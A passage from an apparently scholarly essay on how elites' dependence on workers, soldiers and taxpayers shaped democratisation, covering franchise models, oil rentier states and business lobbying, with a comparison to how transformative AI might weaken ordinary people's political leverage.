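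The model leaves out the difficulty of getting people to act together. Someone who joins a revolution risks being shot, while people who stay home can still benefit if it succeeds. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid this problem by assuming that the rebels can exclude anyone who did not take part from the gains, and by treating the poor as a single player.

Their 2000 paper also has no employers. Each person earns an income from their own stock of skill, land and capital, so nobody can strike, and the elite fears force instead. Labour leverage could still lower μ, because people who already run the factories and railways can probably keep them going after a revolt. But evidence that elites feared revolution does not automatically show that they feared a refusal to work.

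### Why a promise is not enough

An elite facing revolt could offer money and keep its power. In the example with μ at 0.3, suppose the government can collect at most half of the elite's income, because owners would move the rest out of its reach. It can then transfer 25 a year, which raises the others' income to 75. This is more than the 70 they would get from revolt, so they would accept if they could count on the money.

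The others can't count on the elite to go on paying, because it has no reason to do so once the danger of revolt passes. A revolt is possible only in some years, perhaps after a lost war or during a slump, when the army is unreliable and people are in the streets. If the danger returns on average in one year out of five, the others will receive 75 in that year and 50 in the other four, an average of 55. They would do better to revolt while they can, even though the elite is offering them more today than a revolt would bring. This is known as a commitment problem. People do not believe a promise to share income or power, because whoever makes it can break it once the pressure has gone.

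In the model, extending the vote solves the problem. The majority now sets the tax every year, including the quiet years, and receives 75 each time. The elite keeps 25, which is much less than it had but more than it would have after a revolution.

In the model, if a revolt is possible in nine years out of ten, people outside the elite average 72.5 under the elite's promises, which is more than the 70 they would get from revolt. The elite can then keep power by making transfers whenever a revolt is possible. If T is the largest possible transfer as a share of income and q is the share of years in which a revolt is possible, promises are enough when q is at least (θ − μ)/T. In the example that is 0.2/0.25, or 80 per cent of years. So the elite may give the vote to a population that can rarely threaten it, but keep power by making welfare payments to one that almost always can. The example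 values future income as much as present income. Acemoglu and Robinson discount future income, which changes the threshold but not the logic.

Higher inequality makes the elite's promises less effective. If the elite's share rises to 55, the others start from 45, the largest transfer is 27.5, and the danger of revolt must recur in about 91 per cent of years before the others will trust the elite to pay. Democracy can also fail to prevent revolt. If voters started from 50 and the government could collect only 15 a year from the elite, voters would get 65, and a revolt that destroyed 30 per cent of the economy would still leave them better off. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper on the economics prize for Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, their general model also implies that societies sometimes choose institutions that are inefficient for the population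 as a whole.

The solution works only if the elite cannot take the vote back. Otherwise, the vote is no more credible than any other promise. The 2000 paper assumes that the vote is permanent because excluding people becomes difficult once they have formed parties. France fits this assumption poorly. It introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but its parliament took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon's coup followed in 1851. The 2006 book does allow for coups. Later arguments about AI also depend on whether voters keep enough actual power to defend their formal power.

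### What happened in Britain and Germany

The British prime minister Earl Grey expressed the theory's logic when he introduced electoral reform in 1831: "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Over the preceding twenty years, Britain had experienced machine-breaking, the Peterloo massacre of 1819 and, in 1830, riots across the farming counties. But the 1832 Reform Act fits the model badly. It raised the electorate to 813,000 and left some 23 million people without a vote. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that, in their model, a reform that leaves the poor in the minority does not commit the elite to anything. Grey may have prevented a revolution by winning over the middle classes who could have led it, which is a different mechanism.

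The 1867 reform is a better example. It increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency, a year after riots in Hyde Park. Some historians explain it by party competition, since the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli passed a more radical measure than the Liberal one he had just helped to defeat. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Conservatives lost the 1868 election. That alone is weak evidence, because politicians can miscalculate. Their better argument is that the electorate grew by 145 per cent in the boroughs and only 45 per cent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong. This looks more like a party limiting its losses than one looking for votes.

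British taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927. The model predicts a rise, but an immediate one, because its poor majority taxes the rich to the limit at once. Parliament introduced health and unemployment insurance, state pensions and minimum wages only between 1906 and 1914, some forty years after the reform. The First World War also fell between the two tax figures, so the reform may not explain the whole rise. Schooling changed faster, and an Education Act in 1870 committed the government to providing it for everyone.

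Germany had the largest socialist party in Europe and a strong labour movement. Its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, responded with social insurance, and full democracy came only in 1919, after defeat in war. Acemoglu and Robinson argue, in line with their less obvious result, that German workers could trust the payments to continue because they were a constant threat. However, all German men over 25 could already vote for the national parliament after 1870. The elite still kept power over the government, because parliament could not appoint ministers and landlords controlled voting in the countryside.

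South Korea and Taiwan are perhaps clearer cases of redistribution used to prevent a revolt. Both feared that communism would spread from China. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in a 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Neither became democratic until much later. Giving people land is also more credible than promising them a yearly payment, because a government would have to seize the land back from millions of families to reverse it.

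The theory does little to explain why women got the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that the British suffrage campaign did not threaten revolution, and they attribute its success mostly to changing social values. They argue that this fits their theory because enfranchising women did little to redistribute income from rich to poor. Even so, values account for the enfranchisement of half the adult population in their explanation, which makes it harder to dismiss values as a cause of other extensions of the vote.

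### Who was the elite afraid of?

In the 2000 paper, the elite can redistribute income, extend the vote or face revolution, but it cannot use force to stay in power. Carles Boix made repression central in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003). In his account, an elite compares the cost of repression with what it would lose to taxes under democracy. If incomes are fairly equal, the majority has little reason to vote for heavy taxes. If the elite's wealth is mobile, the majority avoids heavy taxes because the money would go abroad. In both cases the rich would lose little to taxes, so they can accept democracy. A landlord in an unequal country can't move his estate, so he has a strong reason to fight democracy.

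Boix's account implies that elites extend the vote most readily where voters can take the least from them. Ricardo had already noticed that owners' ability to leave gives them influence over legislators.

Ben Ansell and David Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), doubt that elites mainly feared the poor majority. They start with groups whose incomes are growing but who have no political power, such as manufacturers, merchants and professionals. An autocratic government could tax or seize these groups' property, so they demand a parliament that can restrain it. Redistribution to the poor plays little part in this argument. When industry creates new fortunes, income inequality rises, and so does the number of people with both a reason to demand protection and the means to fight for it. Unequal landholding has the opposite effect because it reflects the strength of the old elite.

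The accounts therefore disagree about what inequality does.

| Account | Who presses for change | Expected effect of high income inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000 | The poor majority | Democracy more likely, because promises of money fail |
| Their 2006 book, with repression | The poor majority | Democracy most likely at middling inequality |
| Boix, 2003 | The poor majority | Democracy less likely, because the rich resist |
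| Ansell and Samuels, 2014 | Newly rich groups outside the ruling elite | Democracy more likely, unless it is land that is unequal |

Ansell and Samuels explain the 1832 reform well, since it mainly benefited people with property, but they have more difficulty explaining why people without property got the vote. Lord Elcho, who opposed the British reforms of the 1860s, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich", so at least part of the elite feared what Ansell and Samuels play down. The disagreement matters for the leverage link because, if new wealth opened up politics in the nineteenth century, workers' ability to refuse or revolt explains less of the result.

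### Revolutions next door

The economist Roger Congleton objected more generally that countries adopted liberal reforms almost entirely through their existing constitutional rules, according to a passage quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015). He found that no country had a large revolt before every reform, and that many large demonstrations led to no reform. A defender of the theory can answer that an elite which gives way in time will use the ordinary rules and avoid a revolt. But this answer makes the theory very hard to test, because it requires measuring the fear of revolts that never happened.

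Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, did this by looking at revolutions in other countries. An uprising in Paris could encourage opponents of the Danish king and frighten the king, even if nothing had changed inside Denmark. In March 1848, after weeks of news about revolutions elsewhere, he conceded reform to a crowd outside his palace.

They listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938, leaving out coups and civil wars and counting only cases in which at least two armed groups with substantial popular support each held part of the state for a month or more. The main analysis uses the 16 largest. For each country and year, they added up the events in other countries, in some versions giving more weight to countries that were nearby or spoke a related language. They then compared this total with the share of men who could vote in 12 western European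 countries, and with the years in which countries passed major suffrage reforms.

One additional revolution abroad was associated with an increase of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with a 75 per cent rise in the odds of a major reform that year. The two-point figure is an average across many countries that did nothing and a few that enfranchised many people at once. The estimated long-run increase was around 30 points, because the size of the electorate in one year strongly affects its size in the next.

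Liberal ideas spreading across Europe might have caused both revolution and reform. To test this, Aidt and Jensen counted the influential liberal and radical writers, from Victor Hugo to Max Weber, living in or exiled from each country. The effect of foreign revolutions remained after they controlled for these counts. Nearby revolutions had more effect than distant ones, and in 1820, 1830 and 1848 the revolutions came before the reforms, except in Switzerland. When the researchers controlled for anything that affected all the countries in a particular year, the estimate for the distance-weighted measure became a little smaller and less certain. This test is demanding because most countries experience a European revolution in the same year. They also calculated that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole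 result, which makes a coincidence unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

Their results offer little support for Lipset. Schooling and urbanisation mostly made no clear difference, and income mattered only for the timing of reforms. A foreign revolution had a weaker effect in more unequal countries, as Boix would expect if elites there preferred to resist. But the researchers had inequality figures for only some of the countries, and those figures varied little.

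The study does not establish which outsiders the elite feared. Aidt and Jensen define outsiders broadly enough to include workers, liberal middle classes and new industrialists, all of whom took part in the risings of 1830 and 1848. Nearly all of the study's figures are therefore compatible with Ansell and Samuels's account.

Fear of revolution led to concessions besides the vote. Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) argue in *Reforming to Survive* that the Bolshevik revolution of 1917 and the international communist organisation that followed it made elites elsewhere take their own labour movements more seriously. Governments shortened working hours and expanded social transfers for urban workers. In the simple model, such payments stop once the danger has passed. But a legal limit on the working day is harder to withdraw than a cash payment, especially after millions of people have organised their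 lives around it.

### Whose protests bring democracy?

In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig collected data on movements against governments around the world from 1900 to 2006. They recorded whether industrial workers, the urban middle classes, peasants, or religious or ethnic groups dominated each movement, and whether democracy followed.

Movements dominated by industrial workers led to democracy more often than other movements did, and more often than when there was no mass movement. This held when the researchers allowed for other explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. Taken together, worker and middle-class movements were more strongly linked to democracy in urban societies and in recent decades. *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), the researchers' own summary, suggests that workers had unions, international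 labour networks and social democratic parties through which to organise. It compares Tunisia, where organised labour belonged to a broad coalition after the 2011 uprising, with Egypt, where the movement relied mainly on urban professionals. Tunisia became a democracy for some years, and Egypt did not.

Peasant movements rarely brought democracy, even though peasants grew most of the food in many of these countries. Being needed was evidently not enough to win them democracy. Marx had made a similar point about French smallholders, who had no good way to act together. Industrial workers were both needed and organised, and it is hard to tell from this research how much each contributed. If organisation mattered more, people who lose their jobs to machines could keep some influence through parties and associations, but if workers' influence came from their ability to refuse to work, those groups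 could not preserve it.

Selection is also a problem, because workers may be more likely to found unions and march in countries where the regime is already weakening or where a growing economy has made repression expensive. Controlling for other causes reduces this problem but does not remove it.

A more recent study by Dahl and colleagues casts doubt on whether the relationship is stable. They examined mass movements with at least 1,000 participants from 1900 to 2019 and allowed the movements' effect to change over time. Such movements clearly made a transition to democracy more likely from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, but the researchers detected no effect before or after. They also cite figures showing that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from over 65 per cent in the 1990s to 34 per cent after 2010. Differences in protest location, type of movement or government repression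 do not correspond to the change. The researchers think the explanation may lie in rulers' incentives to reform and in the international environment.

These findings contradict the European results less directly than they seem to. Aidt and Jensen test whether fear of revolution led to extensions of the vote, while Dahl and colleagues test whether actual mass movements led countries to cross a threshold of electoral democracy. An elite that extended the vote to avoid a mass movement would support the theory in the first study but might not appear in the second. The recent decline is still hard to reconcile with any view that large protests reliably force governments to change, because protest remained frequent while rulers became better at surviving it.

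### Soldiers as well as workers

States have needed people to fight as well as to produce goods and pay taxes. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage traced the size of thirteen great powers' armies from 1600 to 2000. They attribute the mass army mainly to the railway, which from the nineteenth century could carry and supply far more men than roads and carts. They found little evidence that the French Revolution, the usual explanation, marked a turning point in the share of the population that states mobilised. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made huge armies less useful.

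A mass army might lead to democracy in two ways. First, the government might offer political rights in exchange for service. After Sweden extended conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote". Second, soldiers might refuse to fire on protesters who come from the same families as they do. In the revolt model, conscription therefore makes repression less reliable when the elite needs it. In Germany in 1918, parts of the armed forces revolted, and the old elite had lost its means of repression by the time it conceded a democratic republic.

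The statistical evidence is weaker than the historical examples. In Aidt and Jensen's comparison, being at war was associated with an increase of roughly three to four percentage points in the share of men who could vote, but war had no clear effect on the timing of reforms. They measured whether a country was at war and, in a further test, how many people died, but not how many men it conscripted. Sweden stayed out of the First World War and still moved to full parliamentary government in 1918, when revolution in Russia and Germany and protests at home alarmed its conservatives. Imperial Russia drafted millions of men without giving them any real say in government. Its dependence on them contributed to the tsar's fall in 1917, when soldiers in the capital joined the crowds they had orders to disperse.

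Many democracies ended conscription after the Cold War, and none took the vote away from the men they no longer needed as soldiers. So the vote can outlast one of the needs that may have helped create it. But those governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes, whereas rulers who live on oil revenue can manage with much less of both.

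## 1970 to 2026: oil states as a test of rule without dependence on workers

### Income that few people produce

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing mainly about Iran, used the term rentier state for a country whose government regularly receives large rents from foreigners. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, added that the government must be the main recipient and that only a small part of society helps create the wealth. In the Arab oil states he described, no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force produced and distributed the oil, which supplied over 90 per cent of government revenue.

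This definition requires the money to come from abroad. Tenants must grow something to pay their landlord, so domestic rent can last only if people at home are producing. Foreign payments can support a government even if its people produce little else that anyone wants to buy.

In early modern England and France, rulers who wanted more tax had to bargain with people who could resist paying it and who demanded representation in return. A ruler with oil revenue can avoid this bargain. Beblawi thought that citizens who paid virtually no tax were far less demanding about political participation. In Kuwait, money began to flow from the state to citizens in the early 1950s. Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim's government bought land from leading families at prices that had little to do with its market value, which gave them a stake in the new state.

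Beblawi described two ways the same people could come to control both oil income and government. The few who control the income may use it to take political power, or politicians may take the income from them.

Most citizens of these states still had jobs, often with the government. Beblawi wrote that civil servants usually saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours. Such a job provides an income but little leverage, because the government would lose little if the work stopped. Foreigners did much of the productive work, so the Gulf monarchies do depend on labour, but largely on workers they can deport. These foreigners had no political rights, and governments restricted them more tightly as oil income grew in the 1970s.

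### What the cross-country figures show

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the argument with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored how democratic each country's government was, from 0 to 10, and measured fuel exports as a share of national income. He then checked whether countries with more oil were less democratic five years later than expected from their earlier score, income, Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich industrial countries.

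Ross's model estimated that a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points on the democracy scale. The estimated loss was greater in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 found a field that yielded $10 billion of exports a year, the model predicted a loss of 0.93 points. With an average income of $8,000, the predicted loss was only 0.16 points. The effect extended beyond the Middle East, although controlling for other distinctive features of the Arabian Peninsula reduced the estimate by about 60 per cent.

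Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and farm products did not. Farming needs many more workers, so this result fits the idea of labour leverage. However, income from farm exports goes mostly to private growers, so the government still has to collect taxes. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a ruler's need for workers from the effect of a ruler's need for taxpayers.

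Ross considered three mechanisms. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and prevent independent groups from forming, which he called the rentier effect. They can also spend more on soldiers and police (the repression effect). And oil can make a country rich without moving its people into the industrial and service jobs that give workers specialised skills and more bargaining power (the modernisation effect). He tested the first two by adding measures of each to the model and checking whether the estimated effect of oil shrank.

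| Measure added | Link with democracy | Change in the oil estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from taxes on goods, services, income and profits | Positive | 17 per cent smaller |
| Government consumption | Negative | 7 per cent smaller |
| Government's share of the economy | Negative | None |
| Military spending | Negative, but weak | 6 per cent smaller |
| Military personnel as a share of the labour force | Negative | 7 per cent larger |

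Taxation explained more of the oil effect than either of the other two mechanisms, but its influence faded within two or three years, and most of the effect remained unexplained. The evidence was mixed for the modernisation effect, which is the closest of the three to labour leverage. Countries with more people working in industry were more democratic, but Ross found little sign that oil had kept people out of industrial jobs. He called his tests of the mechanisms suggestive rather than conclusive.

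### Comparing a country with its own past

Kuwait and Denmark differ in far more than oil. If something in a country's older history makes it both autocratic and reliant on oil exports, comparing countries will make oil look like the cause of the autocracy. Researchers can remove the influence of anything that never changes within a country by comparing each country with its own average over time, a method known as fixed effects. Ross tried this and reported in a footnote that the oil effect was no longer statistically significant.

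Haber and Menaldo centred their challenge on this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They assembled data from as early as 1800 to follow countries before and after they became resource producers. They found that democracy fell as resource income rose in only eight of 53 countries that relied on resources. The two rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no conclusive pattern. Their fixed-effects models for larger groups of countries showed no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian, and some suggested the opposite.

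Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and made two main objections. The first was that comparing each country only with its own past can miss the effect of oil. Many countries without oil became democratic after the 1970s. Oil may still have held back a state that became slightly more democratic over the same years, but this shows only in a comparison with countries without oil.

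Andersen and Ross also objected that the long period hid a change. No country produced oil worth $100 a head, in 2007 dollars, before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies took most of the rents from oil outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. By one estimate they cite, expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

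From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, non-producers became democratic at more than twice the producers' rate, or five times if the threshold for counting as a producer is $500 a head. Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's models, keeping the fixed effects but allowing the effect of oil to change around 1980, and found that oil had hindered democracy in the later period.

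The size of this effect is uncertain. In one model, a large rise in oil income ($2,618 a head) lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change dates from 1980, but by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. Andersen and Ross also say they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change, because they lack reliable data on when each government gained control. But their reply explains why one set of researchers found an effect and the other did not, and it fits Beblawi's condition that the government must receive the money.

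Andersen and Ross cite several studies in which oil makes autocracies less likely to become democratic but has no average effect on countries that are already democracies. Kevin Tsui, in *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), used the size of discoveries instead of oil income, because a ruler can choose how fast to pump oil but not how much lies underground. He estimated that a discovery about as large as Iraq's original reserves left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after thirty years. Menaldo replied in *The Institutions Curse* (2016) that exploration also depends on politics, because rulers too weak to collect ordinary taxes have more reason to look for oil. Bad government may therefore come before the oil discoveries.

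Latin America is the main exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* summarises findings by the political scientist Thad Dunning that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise. Dunning explains this with the same reasoning as the models of the franchise. Suppose voters would take 25 of the elite's 50 in taxes. If oil revenue can provide 15 of that 25, the elite loses only 10 under democracy and has less reason to resist it. Oil can therefore strengthen a dictator but also make the rich in a very unequal society less afraid of voters. The outcome would depend on whether the people who control the state or the people who own everything else are the greater obstacle to democracy.

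### Norway, Botswana and the Gulf

Norway had a constitution from 1814, parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for all adults from 1913, long before its oil production began in 1971. By then it also had parties, courts, strong unions and a civil service that could negotiate with oil companies. Its voters decided what to do with the revenue, and the state later put most of it into a savings fund. Norwegians still pay high taxes on their work. Norway therefore has large rents without being a rentier state in Beblawi's sense.

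Wealth could explain Norway's success as easily as its institutions, but Botswana succeeded despite being one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966, a year before prospectors found diamonds at Orapa. In 1995 it relied more on non-fuel minerals than any other country in Ross's data. It has held regular competitive elections since independence, although the same party won all of them until 2024, when it lost and handed over power. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson partly credit assemblies where Tswana commoners could criticise their chiefs long before independence. The first president, Seretse Khama, also persuaded the tribes to give mineral rights to the state before anyone knew how much they were worth, so regions had no mineral wealth of their own to fight over.

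When oil money reached the Gulf monarchies, their ruling families already governed with few formal limits and had British protection. Kuwait differed somewhat from its neighbours in that its ruler had depended on merchants for revenue. In 1938 the merchants forced him to accept an elected council, though he dissolved it within months. Since 1963 Kuwait has usually had an elected parliament that could question ministers, which is more than the other Gulf monarchies have allowed for most of that time. The emir suspended it in 1976, 1986 and 2024. Earlier bargaining seems to have left Kuwaitis with a stronger parliament, but it did not give them the power to stop the emir from suspending it.

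These cases suggest that institutions established before oil money arrives matter a great deal, but Venezuela shows that they do not determine the outcome. It became a major oil producer under a dictator in the 1920s, had a working democracy from 1958, and lost it gradually after 1999. Foreign protection also complicates the comparison, because a ruler with a powerful ally may need neither taxes nor a mass army. American-led forces restored Kuwait's monarchy in 1991 after an Iraqi invasion.

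Gulf rulers still respond to their subjects despite having oil money. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in early 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Most Saudi citizens could not have threatened the state's income by refusing to work, but the king evidently thought it was worth paying to avoid unrest. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers make temporary concessions like this one when people might revolt. The spending left the king's power intact.

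### Miners, tankers and strikes

Research on the rentier state mostly concerns what governments do with the money, but the political theorist Timothy Mitchell studied how people produce and move the fuel. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), he argued that coal had given workers unusual power to stop an industrial economy. Large numbers of miners dug it underground, where managers could not easily supervise them, and it then travelled along a few railway lines to ports, factories and power stations. A strike by miners, railwaymen or dockers soon stopped trains, steel mills and electricity supplies. Mitchell linked this power to the spread of voting rights and social insurance in Europe from the 1880s onwards.

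Oil takes fewer workers to produce than coal for the same amount of energy, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replace many of the people who carried coal. Most coal was burned near the mines, whereas much oil crosses the sea, and a tanker can change course if one port is on strike. Mitchell argued that American officials encouraged western Europe to switch to oil after 1945 partly to weaken coal miners. During the British miners' strike of 1984–85, the government was helped to hold out by its coal stocks, the many miners who kept working, and power stations that burned far more oil than usual.

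Mitchell's account explains more than the general idea that workers are needed, because it identifies which workers could stop what, and how quickly. It doesn't show that coal produces democracy. Germany had hundreds of thousands of miners but no full democracy until 1919. China now mines about half the world's coal, but it bans independent unions, so its miners cannot easily use their power to stop the supply.

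Oil workers have also sometimes had great leverage. In late 1978, strikes in Iran's oil industry cut off most exports, and the shah fled in January 1979. He had oil revenue and a large army, but he still needed a few tens of thousands of oil workers, and soldiers who would obey him. In Venezuela, managers and workers at the state oil company stopped most production in December 2002 to force out President Hugo Chávez. Chávez dismissed about 18,000 of them, accepted the lost output and stayed in office. A small workforce can do great damage by refusing to work, but it is easier to replace than a large one, as the printers at Wapping found.

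### How far oil resembles AI

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, among others, use oil states to argue that AI could leave the powerful with little reason to invest in ordinary people. The evidence supports part of this argument. Since about 1980, autocratic governments with large incomes that don't come from taxing their citizens' work have been better at resisting democratisation. The evidence does not show that such income usually destroys an established democracy, the outcome many people in rich countries fear from AI.

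Who receives the income may matter even more. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, and governments get a share only if they tax the companies or own part of them. This looks more like the oil industry before the 1970s, a period in which Andersen and Ross find no strong effect of oil on democracy. But the oil companies were then mostly foreign to the countries where they drilled, and many had strong backing from their home governments. If a government depended on taxes from a handful of domestic AI firms, its rulers might answer to those firms instead of to the public. Studies of oil revenue provide little evidence about this danger, because most measure the power of governments rather than the power of companies over governments.

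An oil field is a natural asset in a fixed place, so whoever controls the territory can sell the oil on a world market, whatever happens to local wages. AI income depends on machines that age within years, engineers who can leave, and customers who can switch to a cheaper system. If competition is strong, customers will receive much of the gain, which may leave little rent for anyone to control. If a few firms keep rivals out, AI income will be more like oil income.

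The comparison with oil states is also weaker when AI companies depend on domestic customers. A company that sells AI mainly to households and businesses at home earns what Beblawi would call internal rent, and it loses sales if those customers become poor. It could instead sell to other rich owners, to the state or, like an oil exporter, abroad. A small country with large AI exports would therefore resemble a rentier state more closely than a large country that used most of its AI at home.

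AI could also reduce rulers' dependence on workers more than oil has. Rulers with oil revenue still have to hire people to do the work. Gulf governments need foreign builders, nurses and engineers, and every oil state needs soldiers and police who will follow orders. Gulf governments also employ many of their own citizens, partly to keep them loyal. Transformative AI, meaning AI that could do nearly all the cognitive work people do, would replace many of the administrators and engineers whom oil rulers have to hire. If machines could also guard the oil fields and control crowds, a ruler would not face the refusal to obey that helped bring down the shah.

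## 1965 to 2026: measuring how wealth becomes political influence

Research on oil states mostly measures what governments can do to their citizens. Where private owners hold most of the wealth, what those owners can get from an elected government matters more. Owners can organise and lobby, or officials may favour them for fear of losing their investment. An elite that has lost its legal privileges can use its wealth to regain control, and a rich person can own the newspapers and platforms that inform voters.

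### Small groups with large stakes

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to act on it. Suppose an import quota raises the price of sugar, costing each of 100 million households $10 a year, and the whole $1 billion goes to 1,000 growers. A household that campaigns against the quota can save at most $10, and it saves the same $10 if other people campaign instead. Growers are also tempted to let others pay for lobbying. But a grower with a fifth of the industry gains $200 million from the quota and might pay for all the lobbying itself.

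Olson thought large groups could organise only if they compelled people to join or offered members something outsiders could not get. Unions did both, through closed shops like the printers' and benefits for members. Organising this way is harder for people without a workplace, although the AARP, which represents older Americans, has recruited millions of members with insurance and discounts.

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, applied similar reasoning to regulation in 1971. He argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because the state can keep out competitors or fix prices. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks and where railway journeys were long, which meant trucks took less business from the railways.

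Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1994) is a formal model of lobbying. Each organised industry tells the government how much it will contribute for each possible policy. The government then chooses the policy that maximises C + aW, where C is total contributions, W is public welfare and a is the weight the government gives to welfare. Suppose a tariff would raise an industry's profits by 50 and cost everyone else 60, a net loss of 10. The industry must offer at least 10 × a to get it. If a is 1, a contribution of 10 is enough. If a is 6, the industry would have to contribute 60, which is more than the 50 it would gain.

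Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi estimated this weight in 1999 from American trade barriers in 1983. They used contributions only to decide which industries counted as organised, and inferred the weight from how much protection those industries received. The government appeared to put about 98 per cent of the weight on welfare and 2 per cent on contributions, so *a* was around 50 or higher. With *a* at 50, an industry could buy the tariff in the example only if the net loss to the country was 1 or less.

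This is evidence against the view that trade policy simply goes to the highest bidder. But the same estimates implied that organised lobbies represented more than 80 per cent of the population, which is hard to believe. Trade barriers also set industries against each other, since steel users oppose steel tariffs, whereas a tax exemption for one company may have no organised opponents.

### When governments need investors

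Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position even when it doesn't lobby, because governments can encourage owners to invest and hire but can seldom command them to. Kalecki had described business confidence as a veto over full employment, and Lindblom extended the idea to economic policy in general.

In 1988 Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein qualified this argument with a model in which a government could redistribute a great deal of income without reducing investment, if it taxed only the profits that owners took out to consume. Suppose this tax is 40 per cent, and an owner can earn 10 per cent by investing. If she takes out £1 now, she has 60p to spend. If she invests it and takes out £1.10 next year, she has 66p to spend. That is still 10 per cent more, so the tax gives her no reason to invest less.

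The tax does discourage investment if owners see it coming. If it starts next year, the same owner can spend the full £1 today or invest it and have 66p later. Governments are therefore most vulnerable between announcing a policy and putting it into effect. The argument also assumes that owners can't avoid the tax by moving abroad.

Postwar Sweden fits the more optimistic part of the model. It let companies set profits aside tax-free for approved investment, while heavy taxes on wages and consumption paid for a large welfare state. France shows the danger. After its election in 1981, François Mitterrand's Socialist government nationalised banks and raised spending. Money left the country, and by 1983 the government had devalued the franc three times and turned to austerity, though a trade deficit and high inflation also contributed to the reversal. Lindblom's route is generally hard to measure,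 because there is no record of the taxes that officials never propose for fear of how investors would react.

If machines replace much of the workforce, owners will have fewer jobs to withhold. But governments may depend more on owners for tax revenue, and owners can build data centres in many countries.

### Buying back lost power

Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier models explained why elites extended the vote. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), they asked what an elite does afterwards. A small elite chooses how much to invest in actual power, for example through bribery, lobbying or armed groups. Investing more improves its chance of setting the economic rules, and it keeps investing until the last pound spent brings in one pound of expected gain.

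Suppose democracy gives citizens an advantage equal to 10 units of the elite's investment. The last pound the elite spends now brings it more than a pound in return, so it spends more. In the basic model, it adds exactly 10 units, which restores its old chance of winning. Democracy has changed the formal rules and cost the elite money, but the economic rules are as likely to favour the elite as before. Citizens do not match the extra spending because each of them gains too little to contribute, which is Olson's problem.

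The elite exactly cancels citizens' formal advantage only if it can buy each further unit of power at the same price. If that advantage is large enough, the elite stops trying to offset it and democracy becomes secure. In another version of the model, citizens keep the vote but the elite still chooses the economic rules, an outcome Acemoglu and Robinson call captured democracy.

Their main example is the American South. Emancipation and the vote gave Black men formal power after the Civil War, but the planters kept most of the land. They and their allies used violence, fraud and control over credit to regain power, and then changed the law. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904. The planters wanted control largely to keep farm labour cheap. Owners who no longer need workers would lose that motive, though they could still want power to protect their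 property from taxes.

The model is less convincing as a general account of democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson, with Suresh Naidu and Pascual Restrepo, found in 2015 that democratisation raised tax revenue as a share of national income by about 16 per cent in the long run but had no consistent effect on inequality. So elites evidently do not cancel out all of democracy's effects, even if they often limit redistribution.

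### Owning what voters see

A media owner can influence politics in two steps, first by changing what a newspaper or platform carries and then, through that, what its audience believes. Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain studied the first step in 2019, using transcripts from several hundred American television stations. When the Sinclair Broadcast Group bought a set of local stations in 2017, their news moved to the right and covered more national politics and less local politics. Other stations in the same cities did not change in this way, and the new coverage slightly reduced viewership, so local demand does not explain the shift well.

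Murdoch's *Sun* provides evidence about the second step. After years of supporting the Conservatives, it backed Labour in the 1997 election. Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz compared readers of the *Sun* and other papers that switched to Labour with similar people who did not read them. Using interviews with the same voters before and after the switch, they estimated that it persuaded between 10 and 25 per cent of these papers' readers to vote Labour. But Labour's margin was so wide that it would have won anyway, and Murdoch may have been backing the likely winner.

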